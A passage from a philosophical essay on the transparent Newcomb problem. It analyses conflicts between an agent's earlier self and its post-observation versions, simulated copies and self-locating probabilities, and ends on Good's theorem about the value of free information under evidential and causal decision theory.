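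Some people take this literally. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for a person now depends only on their present state of mind. On this view, a person at different times is not one unified decision-maker, so the earlier self counts as another party with their own opinion about what the two versions should do.

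### Each version's own money

Suppose the strict rule applies, and each version counts only the money it receives. The empty-box version gets $1,000 by taking the small box and nothing by leaving it. The full-box version gets $11,000 by taking the small box and $10,000 by leaving it. Each version therefore gets $1,000 more by taking the small box.

Neither version's payoff depends on what the other would do. Once someone sees that the big box is empty, what they would have done if it were full cannot put $10,000 in it. Christiano makes the same point in defense of taking the $1,000, arguing that there is no possible world in which the person sees an empty big box and still ends up with the large prize. If only each version's own winnings mattered, their interests would not conflict, because each does best by taking the $1,000.

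### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each version does better by taking the small box, but a person whose two versions both take it does worse on average than one whose versions both leave it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two suspects decide separately whether to testify against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a variant with identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora will take a drug that stops her forming memories and will wake twice to face the decision. She counts as silent only if she stays silent both times, much as the strict rule requires the right response to both a full box and an empty one. If both twins stay silent, each gets a utility of 3, and if both testify, each gets 2. If only one testifies, she gets 5 and her sister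 gets 0.

Each twin gains by testifying, whatever her sister does. But each would rather they both stay silent than both testify, so both would gain from an enforceable agreement to stay silent.

Given that they exist, the two versions at the boxes are each $1,000 poorer if they leave the small box. The empty-box version gets $0 instead of $1,000, and the full-box version gets $10,000 instead of $11,000. If the two could meet, and each cared only about their own money, they would agree to take the small box.

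The table shows where the earlier self's gain comes from, using the outcomes for 10,000 people with each policy when the predictor errs 1% of the time. Christiano doesn't give these numbers, but they follow from the strict rule and the simple model of error used above.

| Policy | People who see a full box | What each of them gets | People who see an empty box | What each of them gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
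| Never take | 9,900 | $10,000 | 100 | $0 |
| Always take | 100 | $11,000 | 9,900 | $1,000 |
| Take only when empty | 100 | $10,000 | 9,900 | $1,000 |
| Take only when full | 100 | $11,000 | 9,900 | $0 |

Switching from "always take" to "never take" lowers the payoff by $1,000 whether the box is full or empty. Yet the average payoff rises from $1,100 to $9,900, because many more people see a full box.

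We can separate the effect of leaving the small box from the effect of better odds. If the people who always take the small box all left it, but the big boxes stayed as they were, their average would fall by $1,000, from $1,100 to $100. If the share of full big boxes then rose from 1% to 99%, their average would rise by $9,800, to $9,900.

A firm with 9,900 clerks and 100 managers could do something similar by cutting everyone's pay by $1,000 and promoting 9,800 of the clerks. Pay would be lower in both grades, but most of the staff would be better off if managers earn much more than clerks. The comparison is imperfect because a clerk can become a manager, while someone who has seen an empty box can't become someone who saw a full one. Only a person who hasn't looked yet can still hope for a full box.

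### Likelier to exist, but no richer

Christiano's essay says that the person who sees an empty box stops caring about the versions who saw a full one, which suggests that those versions lose something as a result. A commenter objected that if the empty-box version leaves the small box, the full-box versions become more likely to exist but have no reason to expect a better future.

The commenter said this was probably an unimportant nitpick, but it seems more serious because it removes the most obvious meaning of "conflict". Two people's interests conflict when one can gain only at the other's expense. Here the empty-box version gains $1,000 by taking the small box, without changing the full-box version's payoff.

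Perhaps the versions disagree instead about which world should be real. Suppose we weight each version's payoff by the chance that the version exists, counting a version who does not exist as getting $0. If both take the $1,000, the full-box version has a 1% chance of $11,000, worth $110, and the empty-box version has a 99% chance of $1,000, worth $990. If both leave it, the full-box version has a 99% chance of $10,000, worth $9,900, and the empty-box version, which has a 1% chance of existing, gets nothing.

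On this accounting, the two versions' interests conflict. The full-box version gains $9,790 from a plan of never taking, and the empty-box version loses $990. This still isn't a prisoner's dilemma, since one of the two simply loses. In the discussion under the essay, one commenter argued that people who keep their values fixed secure win-win trades among their possible future selves. Another answered that such trades are a small part of the benefit, and that most of it comes from changing which selves exist and from helping some selves at the expense of others. The figures for the boxes support the second commenter, at least in this case, because the empty-box version gives up $1,000 and gets nothing in return.

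But it is odd to give the versions credit in this way. Someone who sees a full box knows that it is full, and they can buy the same things whether the chance of this was 1% or 99%. The same person also stands in front of the boxes either way, and only what they see differs, so the two versions are not like unborn children, only one of whom will get a life. That person might be glad to have seen a full box without thinking that a separate person would otherwise have missed out on existing. Christiano allows that the possible people in his example might have preferences about their own existence, but he doesn't think this changes his basic conclusion.

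The conflict with the earlier self is clearer. Before looking, the person wants to leave the small box whatever they see, but afterwards each version would rather take it. If the full-box version is sure to leave it, the earlier self expects $9,900 when the empty-box version would leave it too and $1,090 when they would not. The empty-box version's willingness to leave it is therefore worth $8,810 to the earlier self, but acting on it costs the empty-box version $1,000. If instead the empty-box version is sure to leave the small box, the earlier self expects $9,900 when the full-box version would leave it too and $110 when they would not, so the full-box version's willingness is worth $9,790 to the earlier self.

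The earlier self and whichever version comes next are both real, and they want different things from the same act, either because their preferences have changed or because they have learned what is in the box. Their conflict therefore doesn't depend on treating a chance of existing as a benefit to people who aren't real. With one person and one big box, Christiano's phrase about a conflict between copies is misleading, because each version is in conflict with the person they were before looking. The two versions are in conflict with each other only if they care about which of them was more likely to exist.

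### Three copies at once

In Christiano's starkest version of the problem, the predictor runs detailed simulations of the person to decide whether to fill the big box. One simulated copy sees an empty box, and another sees a full one. The predictor then fills the real box or leaves it empty, and the third copy, the person outside the simulation, looks at it. Christiano says the problem is that these three copies "can't get along".

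The objection about existence has much less force here. Both simulated copies exist whatever anyone chooses, because the predictor has to run both simulations before deciding whether to fill the big box, and the person outside exists too. If both copies leave the small box, the person outside finds $10,000 in the big one, but if either copy takes it, they find the big box empty and can get at most $1,000. So a simulated copy can make a large difference to someone who will exist either way. The person outside has this stake in the simulations until they look, after which the big box is simply full or empty.

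Either simulated copy can keep the person outside the simulations from getting the $10,000, but that person can do nothing for either copy, because the simulations are over by the time the real box is ready. This is another difference from the twins, each of whom can help or harm the other.

Christiano thinks a selfish simulated copy would have no reason to leave the small box, even if someone explained all this to it. Leaving the box would only benefit a different human, outside the simulation, whom the copy no longer cares about. The copy does better to take the money, in case it is actually outside the simulation and the $1,000 is real.

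The conflict depends largely on the possibility that a selfish copy is outside the simulation. If the copy knew for certain that they were in a simulation that would end as soon as they chose, they would gain nothing by taking the small box. Their interests would then not conflict with those of the person outside, and the slightest goodwill would be enough to make them leave the box. But a selfish copy who might be outside would be risking real money for a stranger by leaving it.

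### Two copies and a choice of pleasures

The discussion under Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* contains a simpler conflict, in which one of two copies can either have one unit of pleasure or give the other copy two. There is no predictor, and both copies exist whichever option the chooser picks.

If the chooser keeps the one unit, another copy goes without two, and that copy can say exactly what they lost and whose choice caused the loss. Nobody can do this in the single-box problem. A full-box version can't complain that the empty-box version's choice made them poorer, and if the agent never sees a full box, there is no full-box version to complain.

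The earlier self has a reason to object in both problems. A person who is about to be copied and cares equally about both copies values the selfish choice at half a unit on average and the generous one at a whole unit. But in Dai's case the copies also conflict directly with each other, and even a bystander who had never met the person before the copying could see that the selfish choice creates less total pleasure.

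The example gives only one copy a choice, so it isn't a prisoner's dilemma either. It becomes one if both can choose. If both are generous, each gets two units. If both are selfish, each gets one. If only one is selfish, that copy gets three units, the one it keeps and two from the other copy, which gets nothing. Each copy does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do worse when both are selfish than when both are generous, just as with Dorothea and Theodora. The two versions at the boxes both have a choice already, but they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma because the $1,000 that one leaves behind never reaches the other.

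### Who makes the sacrifice under each fill rule

Under the strict rule, the earlier self has a reason to want both versions to leave the small box, while the other two rules let one of them take it. The table shows what each version gives up under the plan that is best before looking, along with the average at an error rate of 1%.

| Fill rule | Best plan before looking | Full-box version | Empty-box version | Average |
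|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Never take | gives up $1,000 and gets $10,000 | gives up $1,000 and gets nothing | $9,900 |
| Full-box rule | Take only when empty | gives up $1,000 and gets $10,000 | gives up nothing and gets $1,000 | $9,910 |
| Empty-box rule | Take only when full | gives up nothing and gets $11,000 | gives up $1,000 and gets nothing | $10,890 |

Under the full-box rule, the empty-box version doesn't have to sacrifice anything. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* points out that once the person sees an empty box, taking the small prize and leaving it are both consistent with the prediction. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* uses the full-box rule in a computer simulation of competing agents, in which any agent that sees only the small prize takes it.

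Christiano's description of an empty-box version who abandons the others therefore doesn't fit the full-box rule. Under that rule, the earlier self's conflict is with the full-box version, who would like $11,000 but has to settle for $10,000. Like the hitchhiker who has reached town, this person already has what they are paying for. Someone who leaves $1,000 beside an empty box gives up the same amount but has nothing to show for it, which may be why many people find that absurd but consider paying the driver reasonable.

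Under the empty-box rule, the only version who gives up money is the one who sees an empty box. This is by far the cheapest arrangement in total. Of 10,000 people who follow the best plan, only 100 give up $1,000, for a combined cost of $100,000, whereas under the strict rule all 10,000 do, at a cost of $10 million. But it is also the hardest arrangement to justify to the person who pays, because the full-box versions get both prizes.

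If the predictor never errs, nobody who follows the best plan under the strict or empty-box rule ever sees an empty box. The empty-box version's sacrifice then stays hypothetical (unless the predictor simulates it), although the person must be willing to make it. Under the strict and full-box rules, however, the full-box version of someone who follows the best plan actually leaves $1,000 behind, and does so every time if the predictor is perfect.

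### When both versions want the same thing

Suppose the two versions care only about how much money the person outside receives, perhaps because it will all go to the same charity. Each version still decides only what to do about the box they can see. Suppose also that each treats their choice as helping to determine the prediction, as a simulated copy's choice would. Without that assumption, an altruist who cared only about the actual world would still take the $1,000 beside an empty box.

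Under the strict rule, the payoffs of the four policies fit in a two-by-two table, with each policy's average payoff at a 1% error rate in brackets.

| | Full-box version leaves | Full-box version takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Empty-box version leaves** | $10,000 ($9,900) | $0 ($110) |
| **Empty-box version takes** | $1,000 ($1,090) | $1,000 ($1,100) |

The versions now have nothing to disagree about, since each square is worth the same to both, but they may still not end up in the best one. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Both versions leaving the small box is an equilibrium, because either one would lower the payout by taking it.

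It is also an equilibrium for both versions to take the small box. If the full-box version would take it, an empty-box version who leaves it cuts the payout from $1,000 to nothing. If the empty-box version would take it, a full-box version who leaves it gains nothing if the predictor is perfect, and loses $10 on average if the predictor errs 1% of the time. Two versions with the same goal can therefore be stuck with a tenth of the money they could have had.

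Game theorists have met this difficulty in games of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets something she once knew. One approach treats the player at each decision point as a separate self. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that this approach assumes she cannot influence her choices at the other points. The plan that is best in advance is then always an equilibrium. But Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe this kind of equilibrium as a weaker standard than optimal play, so a player can meet it without finding the best plan.

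Tewolde and colleagues' running example is a forgetful penalty taker. She picks a side before the whistle, forgets which one she picked, and picks again just before she kicks. She can score only if she picks the same side both times. She wants to score the whole time, but she can still fail to coordinate with herself. The person at the boxes hasn't forgotten anything, but neither the empty-box version nor the full-box version can observe or control what the other would do. Tewolde and colleagues also mention agents that first go through a simulation and must later act without knowing what they did in it, which is close to Christiano's three copies.

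The coordination problem at the boxes is fairly mild, because the prize is large enough that even a little trust in the other version justifies leaving the small box. Let p be the probability the empty-box version assigns to the full-box version leaving the small box. With a perfect predictor, leaving it is worth $10,000p to the empty-box version, and taking it is worth $1,000 whatever the full-box version does. So the empty-box version should leave the small box if p is greater than 10%.

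The full-box version needs even less confidence that the other version would leave. With a perfect predictor, leaving costs nothing if the empty-box version would take, because the payout is $1,000 either way. If the empty-box version would leave, leaving raises the payout from nothing to $10,000. Any chance that the empty-box version would leave is therefore enough. At an error rate of 1%, leaving risks $10 to gain $9,790, so the full-box version should leave if that chance is above about one in a thousand. The bad equilibrium lasts only if each version is very confident that the other would take.

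The two versions can't get stuck in this way under the full-box or empty-box rule. If both would take the small box, the payout is $1,000. Under the full-box rule, the full-box version can raise it to $10,000 on its own by leaving the small box. Under the empty-box rule, the empty-box version can raise it to $11,000 in the same way. Under the strict rule, either version can keep the big box empty, but neither can get it filled alone.

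## Could the person who sees an empty box be part of the prediction?

Two versions of a person who share a goal can get the big box filled only if their choices help to determine the prediction. Someone who sees an empty box could have reason to think that their choice literally does. If the predictor simulates people in detail to forecast what they will do, one simulated copy will see an empty box and won't be able to tell that the box isn't real. Anyone who sees an empty box might be that copy. If they are, the predictor hasn't filled the real box yet, and their choice will help to determine whether she does.

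Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which of several people you are. The statistician Radford Neal applied it to the ordinary Newcomb problem in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Aaronson calls predicting your choice "you-complete" because he thinks a reliable predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of you. Neal says the copy will be conscious if functionalism is right that a mind depends on how something works and not on what it is made of.

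In the ordinary problem, the possibility of being a simulation gives even a follower of CDT a reason to take only the opaque box. Cooper and colleagues suppose that the person is equally likely to be real or simulated. A simulated copy who takes one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box, while a real person who takes one box gives up $1,000. On average, taking one box is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both.

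This calculation doesn't carry over directly to the transparent problem. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal assumes that a person's decision gives them no evidence about whether they are real, which is reasonable when the copy and the real person face the same closed box. But when the box is transparent, the number of copies who see it empty depends on what they would do after seeing it empty.

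### Who sees the empty box

The table assumes the strict rule and a perfect predictor for Christiano's three-copy version, which has two simulated copies and one real person. It also assumes that a selfish person values only money they can really spend.

| Policy | Who sees an empty box | Chance that someone who sees it is real | What a selfish person expects there | What the real person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
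| Never take | one simulated copy | 0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Always take | one simulated copy and the real person | ½ | $500 | $1,000 |
| Take only when empty | one simulated copy and the real person | ½ | $500 | $1,000 |
| Take only when full | one simulated copy and the real person | ½ | $0 | $0 |

Christiano's figure of 50% is right for someone who takes the small box when the other is empty. Both the real person and a simulated copy see the empty box, so a purely self-interested person has an even chance of getting a real $1,000 and expects $500 from taking the small box. If they would never take it, only a simulated copy sees an empty box, and that copy gets nothing. The selfish person therefore takes the small box, as they would if they ignored the possibility of being simulated.

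As the last column shows, the real person gets $1,000 if the copy takes the small box and $10,000 if the copy leaves it, provided that the full-box version would leave it too. A copy who cares about the real person's money should therefore leave the small box and walk away with nothing.

A follower of CDT who cares about the real person agrees. Suppose they expect to follow "take only when empty", so that on seeing an empty box they are equally likely to be real or simulated. If they are the simulation, leaving the small box gets the real person $10,000 instead of $1,000. If they are real, leaving it costs $1,000. The average gain from leaving it is ½ × $9,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $4,000, so they should drop their plan to take it. Leaving it would be better on average at any chance above 10% of being the simulation.

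The proposal therefore works only for people who would care about the real person if they turned out to be the simulation. Neal thinks nearly everyone would, and he doubts that not caring is coherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who doesn't care about people who closely resemble them couldn't consistently care about their own future self. Since decisions affect only the future, they would then have no selfish reason to prefer one choice over another.

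This seems too quick, because a selfish person could care about whoever will remember what they are going through now. Their future self will remember it, but the real person won't remember the simulated copy's minutes in front of the box. Christiano's selfish copy may be cold, but their desires are consistent.

### One simulation or two

Dawn Drescher's *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb’s Problem* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares several ways a predictor might run the simulations. (Gary Drescher, who made both boxes transparent, is a different person.) If the predictor simulates both situations, Dawn Drescher puts the chance of being in a simulation at two thirds, compared with Christiano's 50%.

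Her figure covers all three copies, whatever they see, while Christiano's covers only those who see an empty box. The two figures are consistent. Among the copies of someone who always takes, two thirds see an empty box, and half of those are simulated. The remaining copy sees a full box and is also simulated. The simulated share of all the copies is therefore ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 1 = ⅔.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* presents two principles as the main competitors for assigning such probabilities, and both give this answer. According to the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence that there are many people in your position, so you should favor each possibility in proportion to how many such people it contains. According to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you had been drawn at random from your reference class, the group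 of people you count yourself among. The two principles agree here because there are three copies whatever happens, and two of them are simulated.

SIA and SSA give different probabilities of being simulated when the number of copies is uncertain. Drescher describes a predictor who simulates one situation and runs the other only if the copy's choice clashes with what she showed them. If she first shows a full box to someone who never takes the small box, they leave the small one as expected and she stops, so there are two copies, one of them simulated. If she shows them an empty box first, she has to run the other simulation as well, so there are three copies, two of them simulated. If she is equally likely to start with either, SIA gives the five possible positions equal weight, and three of them are simulated, so the probability of being simulated is 60%. SSA gives each starting order a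 weight of one half before dividing it among the copies, so the probability is ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅔, or about 58%.

That difference won't change anybody's choice. Drescher points out that even a small chance of being simulated would be enough reason for an agent who wants a high final payoff to leave the small box, since her big box holds $1,000,000 and doing so can multiply the payoff by 1,000. Her main doubt is whether followers of CDT and EDT can use the fact that all their copies will make the same choice in the same situation.

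The situation the predictor shows the copies matters more than the number of copies she runs. In the version of Drescher's scheme that takes the least computation, the predictor simulates only one situation. If she shows the copy a full box, she is applying the full-box rule and doesn't need to simulate anyone seeing an empty one. A person who sees an empty box is then certainly real and should take the $1,000, however much they care about their copies. If she shows the copy an empty box, she is applying the empty-box rule, and the selfish person expects $500 from taking the money and nothing from leaving it, as under the strict rule.

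### Nothing to lose?

A commenter under Christiano's essay thought his 50% was a mistake and even a selfish person should leave the small box. If the predictor is perfect, a person who takes the small box beside a full one can't be real, because the predictor would have left their real box empty. They may as well leave it, since simulated money is worthless. If they resolve to do that, then see an empty box and leave the small one there too, they again can't be real, because the predictor fills the real box of anyone who never takes the small one, so the $1,000 they give up is only simulated.

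The commenter is right about the people who leave the money, given their resolution about the full box. Without that resolution they could be real, like the unlucky person who takes the money only when the box is full. But the money is imaginary only because they leave it. If they were going to take it, there would be an even chance that both they and the money were real. A selfish follower of EDT compares the news each choice would bring. Taking the money brings $500 on average, while leaving it brings the news that they are a simulation with nothing to gain.

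Vladimir Nesov described the general pattern in a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021). An agent's policy determines how its instances act, and can also determine which instances exist. Here, a policy of never taking the thousand dollars ensures that no real person ever sees an empty box. The policy doesn't help a selfish copy who sees an empty box and wants to be real.

The commenter's argument works better for a selfish follower of CDT, who treats the chance that they are real as fixed while they choose. If they are already certain that they never take the $1,000, that chance is zero when they see an empty box, so taking the money would gain them nothing. They then have no reason either to change their plan or to stick to it, but any doubt about what they will do gives them a reason to take the money.

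An imperfect predictor also tips selfish people toward taking the small box. Suppose the simulations are accurate, but a careless assistant, a character Neal mentions, fills the large box wrongly one time in a hundred. Among people who never take the small box, one real person then sees an empty box for every 100 simulated copies who do. Anyone who sees it has a 1 in 101 chance of being real, so leaving the small box costs them $9.90 on average. That is a small loss, but a selfish person gains nothing from leaving the box to offset it.

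### A predictor who simulates nobody

This assumes that the predictor runs simulations, but she may not need to. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, what they read and how they worship. A predictor there might be right 80% of the time by using church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. If she uses records like these, her prediction contains no simulated person looking at an empty box, so anyone who sees one is real, and leaving the $1,000 behind won't put anything in it.

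This objection applies to most cases of the puzzle, which arises even if the predictor is right only a little over 55% of the time. Neal thinks the predictor needs a simulation only for accuracies such as 99.99%, which require her to foresee whether a stray memory will surface or a pencil lead will break. He also doubts that anyone could simulate people so well. According to quantum physics, nobody can duplicate a person's exact physical state without disturbing it, and a slight inaccuracy could reverse some people's choices.

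Cooper and colleagues suggest that a person should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. They argue that if something is certain to act exactly as you do, you might treat it as an exact copy of yourself, whatever is going on inside it. They extend this to less reliable predictors by modelling them as if they sometimes ran simulations. For example, a predictor who is right 75% of the time could toss a coin, simulating the person on tails and filling the box at random on heads. Under SIA, the person then has a one-in-three chance of being the simulation. Someone who thinks that facing the choice is no evidence about the coin would put the chance at one in four. Either figure is high enough for a follower of CDT to take only the opaque box.

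The model shows what a person would have to believe for CDT to give this advice, but not that the belief is reasonable when they know the predictor used bowling scores. A detailed simulation might experience seeing an empty box, so someone who sees one can wonder whether they are the simulation. Bowling scores don't experience anything, so a prediction based on them gives the person little reason to wonder whether they are part of it. FDT avoids this difficulty because people who follow it choose as if they were settling the forecast, without having to believe that they might be inside it.

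### What is the simulation for?

Another of Christiano's commenters raised a further problem, which applies even to a person who knows that the predictor simulates people. The predictor might be simulating them for a reversed game, in which she puts $10,000 in the real box if and only if the simulated copy takes the $1,000. A copy who wanted to help the real person should then take the $1,000. So the copy needs a view about how likely they are to be a simulation and how their choice will affect the world outside.

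We can work out how much doubt it takes to change the answer. Suppose a copy who sees an empty box has an even chance of being real. If they are simulated, let r be the chance that they are there for the reversed game, and suppose that the right choice is worth $9,000 to the real person in either game. The average gain from leaving the small box is then

½ × 9,000(1 − r) − ½ × 9,000r − ½ × 1,000 = 4,000 − 9,000r dollars.

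Leaving is better if r is below 4/9, or about 44%. If the two games are equally likely, the benefits to the real person cancel out, and only the risk of giving up a real $1,000 remains.

The copy can't work out r from what they see, since the predictor could show the same scene and explain the same rules for either purpose. If we stipulate that the person knows the fill rule and knows that any simulation serves it, then r is zero and the objection disappears. Without that guarantee, the person's case is weaker. They might still think the announced game more likely than its exact opposite, since the predictor has at least described it to them, and the calculation only requires them to think it modestly more likely. Neal sets aside a more drastic worry, that there is no real participant and no money. That possibility doesn't favor either choice, because nobody outside the simulation would benefit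 from what the copy did.

### Never fully updating

Christiano also considers an extreme version of the proposal that doesn't depend on how the predictor works. Whenever what he would do on seeing something affects what happens when he doesn't see it, he could say that a version of him inside the hypothetical does see it, and that he might be that version. He would then never fully update on any observation. On seeing an empty box, he would always think that the real one might be full, or that the predictor might not have decided yet.

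Christiano says that on this view CDT, EDT and UDT all agree. He limits the claim to people with no indexical preferences. The limit is necessary because, in the three-copy case, a selfish follower of EDT takes the small box for an expected $500, while the best policy, judged before the simulations, is to leave it.

Even among people who care only about the real person's money, "agree" is a little strong for CDT. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the prediction varies smoothly with the probabilities in a person's policy, some self-locating beliefs make CDT permit the policy that is best in advance. They extend the result to people who might make different observations, as at the glass boxes. But CDT can also permit always taking, the worse of the two equilibria between the empty-box and full-box versions. And where the prediction can jump as those probabilities change, they construct a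 case in which no reasonable self-locating beliefs would make CDT permit the best policy. They count beliefs as reasonable, roughly, if the person takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy who might exist and gives no credence to situations that cannot arise.

Christiano only partly accepts the extreme version. He still thinks about what he wants for worlds that he would ordinarily say he knows don't exist, as he did when he described the empty box as changing a person's preferences. But he cares about those worlds in large part because he isn't certain whether he is thinking about a world that doesn't exist, or whether he is the one who doesn't exist and someone in a real world is thinking about him.

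## Why does the outcome look tragic, and to whom?

A follower of EDT sees that the big box is empty and takes the $1,000. Christiano writes that, to the person at the start of the process, "the whole thing is a great tragedy". The size of the loss alone can't explain the word "tragedy", since the follower of EDT leaves $1,000 richer, and someone who left the $1,000 beside an empty box would get nothing.

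Hedden's definition in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2015) fits better. He holds that a misfortune is tragic because someone can foresee it well in advance. Sometimes only the audience can foresee it, but in other tragedies the protagonist can also see that their own desires will lead to their ruin, and goes ahead anyway.

Before looking at the boxes, a follower of EDT can work out that they will take the small box whatever they see, that the predictor has probably worked this out too, and that the big box is therefore probably empty. They could avoid the loss, at least in the sense that nothing prevents them from leaving the $1,000 on the table. Yet neither version of the agent acts foolishly by their own standards, since the earlier self prefers the policy that pays best on average and the one who sees an empty box prefers $1,000 to nothing.

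Plain bad luck is different. At an error rate of 1%, one in a hundred people who never take the small box find the big one empty and go home with nothing. Their earlier selves are sorry about the result but would want them to choose the same way again.

The EDT follower's loss also differs from a loss caused by plain error. A follower of UDT who wrongly thought the predictor filled the big box by tossing a coin would decide always to take the small box, and would lose as much on average as the follower of EDT. Explaining the fill rule to them before they looked would solve the problem, but it wouldn't help the follower of EDT, who already understands the rule.

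Unusually for a tragedy, the loss is settled before the person acts, because the predictor fills the big box or leaves it empty before they look. Taking the $1,000 therefore doesn't cause the loss. The person loses the $10,000 because they are someone who would take the $1,000. Once the predictor has made her forecast, a CDT follower's earlier self approves of taking the small box. Only a still earlier self, from before the forecast, has reason to grieve, because that self would have wanted the later versions to act differently.

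### Who has a complaint?

The version who sees an empty big box ends up with $1,000 that they would have left behind under the earlier self's plan. They may well wish they had found $10,000 instead of an empty box, but they would regret their choice only if they wished they had left the $1,000 behind.

The version who sees a full box has even less to complain about. Someone who always takes both boxes sees a full one only if the predictor errs, and then gets $11,000. The earlier self's complaint is about the versions who would have seen a full box under a better policy, and those versions never appear.

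Only the earlier self has a grievance, and it isn't obvious that their view should count for more than the others'. One argument for giving it more weight is that the earlier self is impartial, since they don't know which version they will become and weigh each version by its probability. But the empty-box version gets nothing in return for following the impartial plan.

The earlier self doesn't get priority just because it comes first. Christiano's creature, whose values change at midnight, is devoted to art on Monday and also regards its switch to happiness on Tuesday as a loss, but that doesn't give its Monday self authority over its later selves. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that if we think of the successive selves as separate agents, locking in the earlier self's values looks a lot like brainwashing the later ones.

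Lenman's *Reasons without Humans* discusses Hedden's principle that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your reasoning as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Someone who accepts this principle, which is part of time-slice rationality, would give the earlier self's disappointment no more weight than a stranger's.

The version who sees the empty box knows more about its contents than the earlier self did. But the earlier self had already considered that the box might be empty and knew that taking the small box would then pay $1,000. The two disagree about whether to take it because the earlier self also counts what happens if the box is full.

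Which view matters more depends on the question. The earlier self's view takes into account both the possibility of seeing a full box and that of seeing an empty one, so it is the right view for deciding what kind of person to be, or what to hope for a friend who is about to look. But someone deciding what to do with the $1,000 in front of them needs a further reason to defer to a self who no longer exists. Calling the outcome a tragedy is a judgment about the whole episode, so it comes more naturally to the earlier self or an onlooker than to the person holding the money.

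### Closing one's eyes

Christiano mentions that a follower of EDT can avoid this outcome simply by keeping their eyes closed. They then face something like the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which leaving the small box is evidence that the big one is full. At an error rate of 1%, they can expect $9,900 on average if they leave the small box and $1,100 if they take it, so they leave it. If they look, they will take the small box whatever they see, and can expect only $1,100. They should therefore be willing to pay up to $8,800 for a blindfold.

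This works only if the predictor foresees that the person will wear the blindfold and bases her decision on what they will do while wearing it. The strict rule, read literally, depends on what the person would do if they saw the big box full and if they saw it empty, and a blindfold changes neither answer. A follower of EDT would take the small box in both cases, so the predictor would leave the big box empty, and forgoing the $1,000 with their eyes closed would gain them nothing. Christiano seems to assume that the predictor does take the blindfold into account, since he says that closing their eyes would have got them the $10,000.

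A follower of CDT gains nothing from a blindfold under either rule. They treat the contents of the big box as fixed, so they take the small box too, with or without the blindfold, and the predictor expects them to.

### Good's theorem

Paying to avoid free information seems perverse. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state the theorem informally as the claim that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing. "Free" here means without any cost, including time and missed opportunities. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, explains that Good's result and an earlier one by L. J. Savage apply to people who update by conditionalization. When such people learn something for certain, they replace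 their probability for each proposition with its probability given what they have learned.

The proof compares two sums:

value of choosing now = the highest total, for any single act, of Σ P(answer) × (value of that act, given the answer)

value of looking first = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best act, given that answer)

Someone who looks before choosing can pick the best act for each answer, while someone who chooses now has to use one act for all of them. Looking first can't have a lower expected value, because a person who looks can still choose that same act every time.

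Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a bet that wins $1 if a horse called Red Rum wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. Suppose Red Rum has a 50% chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster predicts a win half the time, and the horse wins 80% of the time when he does and 20% of the time when he doesn't. Someone who bets only when he predicts a win makes an average of ½ × ($0.80 − $0.20) = 30 cents.

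Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, shows how the same reasoning goes wrong for EDT. In a case he calls Newcomb Revelation, a person facing the ordinary problem can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has allowed for how they will respond to this offer. We can repeat his argument with the smaller prizes. A follower of EDT who is sure that they won't look and will leave the small box thinks the big one is 99% likely to be full. The formula then puts the value of looking first at

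0.99 × $11,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $10,900,

which is $1,000 more than they expect from leaving the small box with their eyes closed. But people who look average only $1,100.

The mistake is to use the person's current probability that the box is full as the probability that they will see a full box if they look. For Red Rum, the equivalent step is harmless, because listening to the tipster doesn't make a favorable tip more or less likely. For a follower of EDT at the boxes, the probability of an empty box is 1% if they leave the small box without looking, but 99% if they look, because they will then take the small box. To repair the proof, Schwarz has to assume that each answer is as likely if the person looks first as if they act without looking, which is false here.

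Good's theorem fails for EDT even though looking doesn't empty the box. EDT uses conditional probabilities, so a correlation between looking and finding the box empty is enough. CDT uses only what looking would cause, and looking wouldn't cause the box to be empty. The theorem therefore holds for a follower of CDT in this case, but looking gains them nothing because it doesn't change their choice.

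Followers of CDT can still have reason to avoid free information in other cases. In one of Schwarz's examples, a person can take a black box or a white box, and may first look outside to see whether it is raining. A predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected them to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected them not to, and left the other box empty. The person thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, and would rather not look. If they don't look, they will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If they do, they will become confident that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by their original probabilities.

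Ahmed and Salow instead advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way to do this. This advice gives a follower of EDT no reason to look into the big box, since they would take the small one whatever they saw.

### Newcomb with Looking

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, analyze a two-step problem they call Newcomb with Looking. The agent first decides whether to look into the opaque box, at no cost, and then takes either that box alone or both boxes. The prizes are the original $1,000,000 and $1,000, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the opaque box starts with an even chance of being full.

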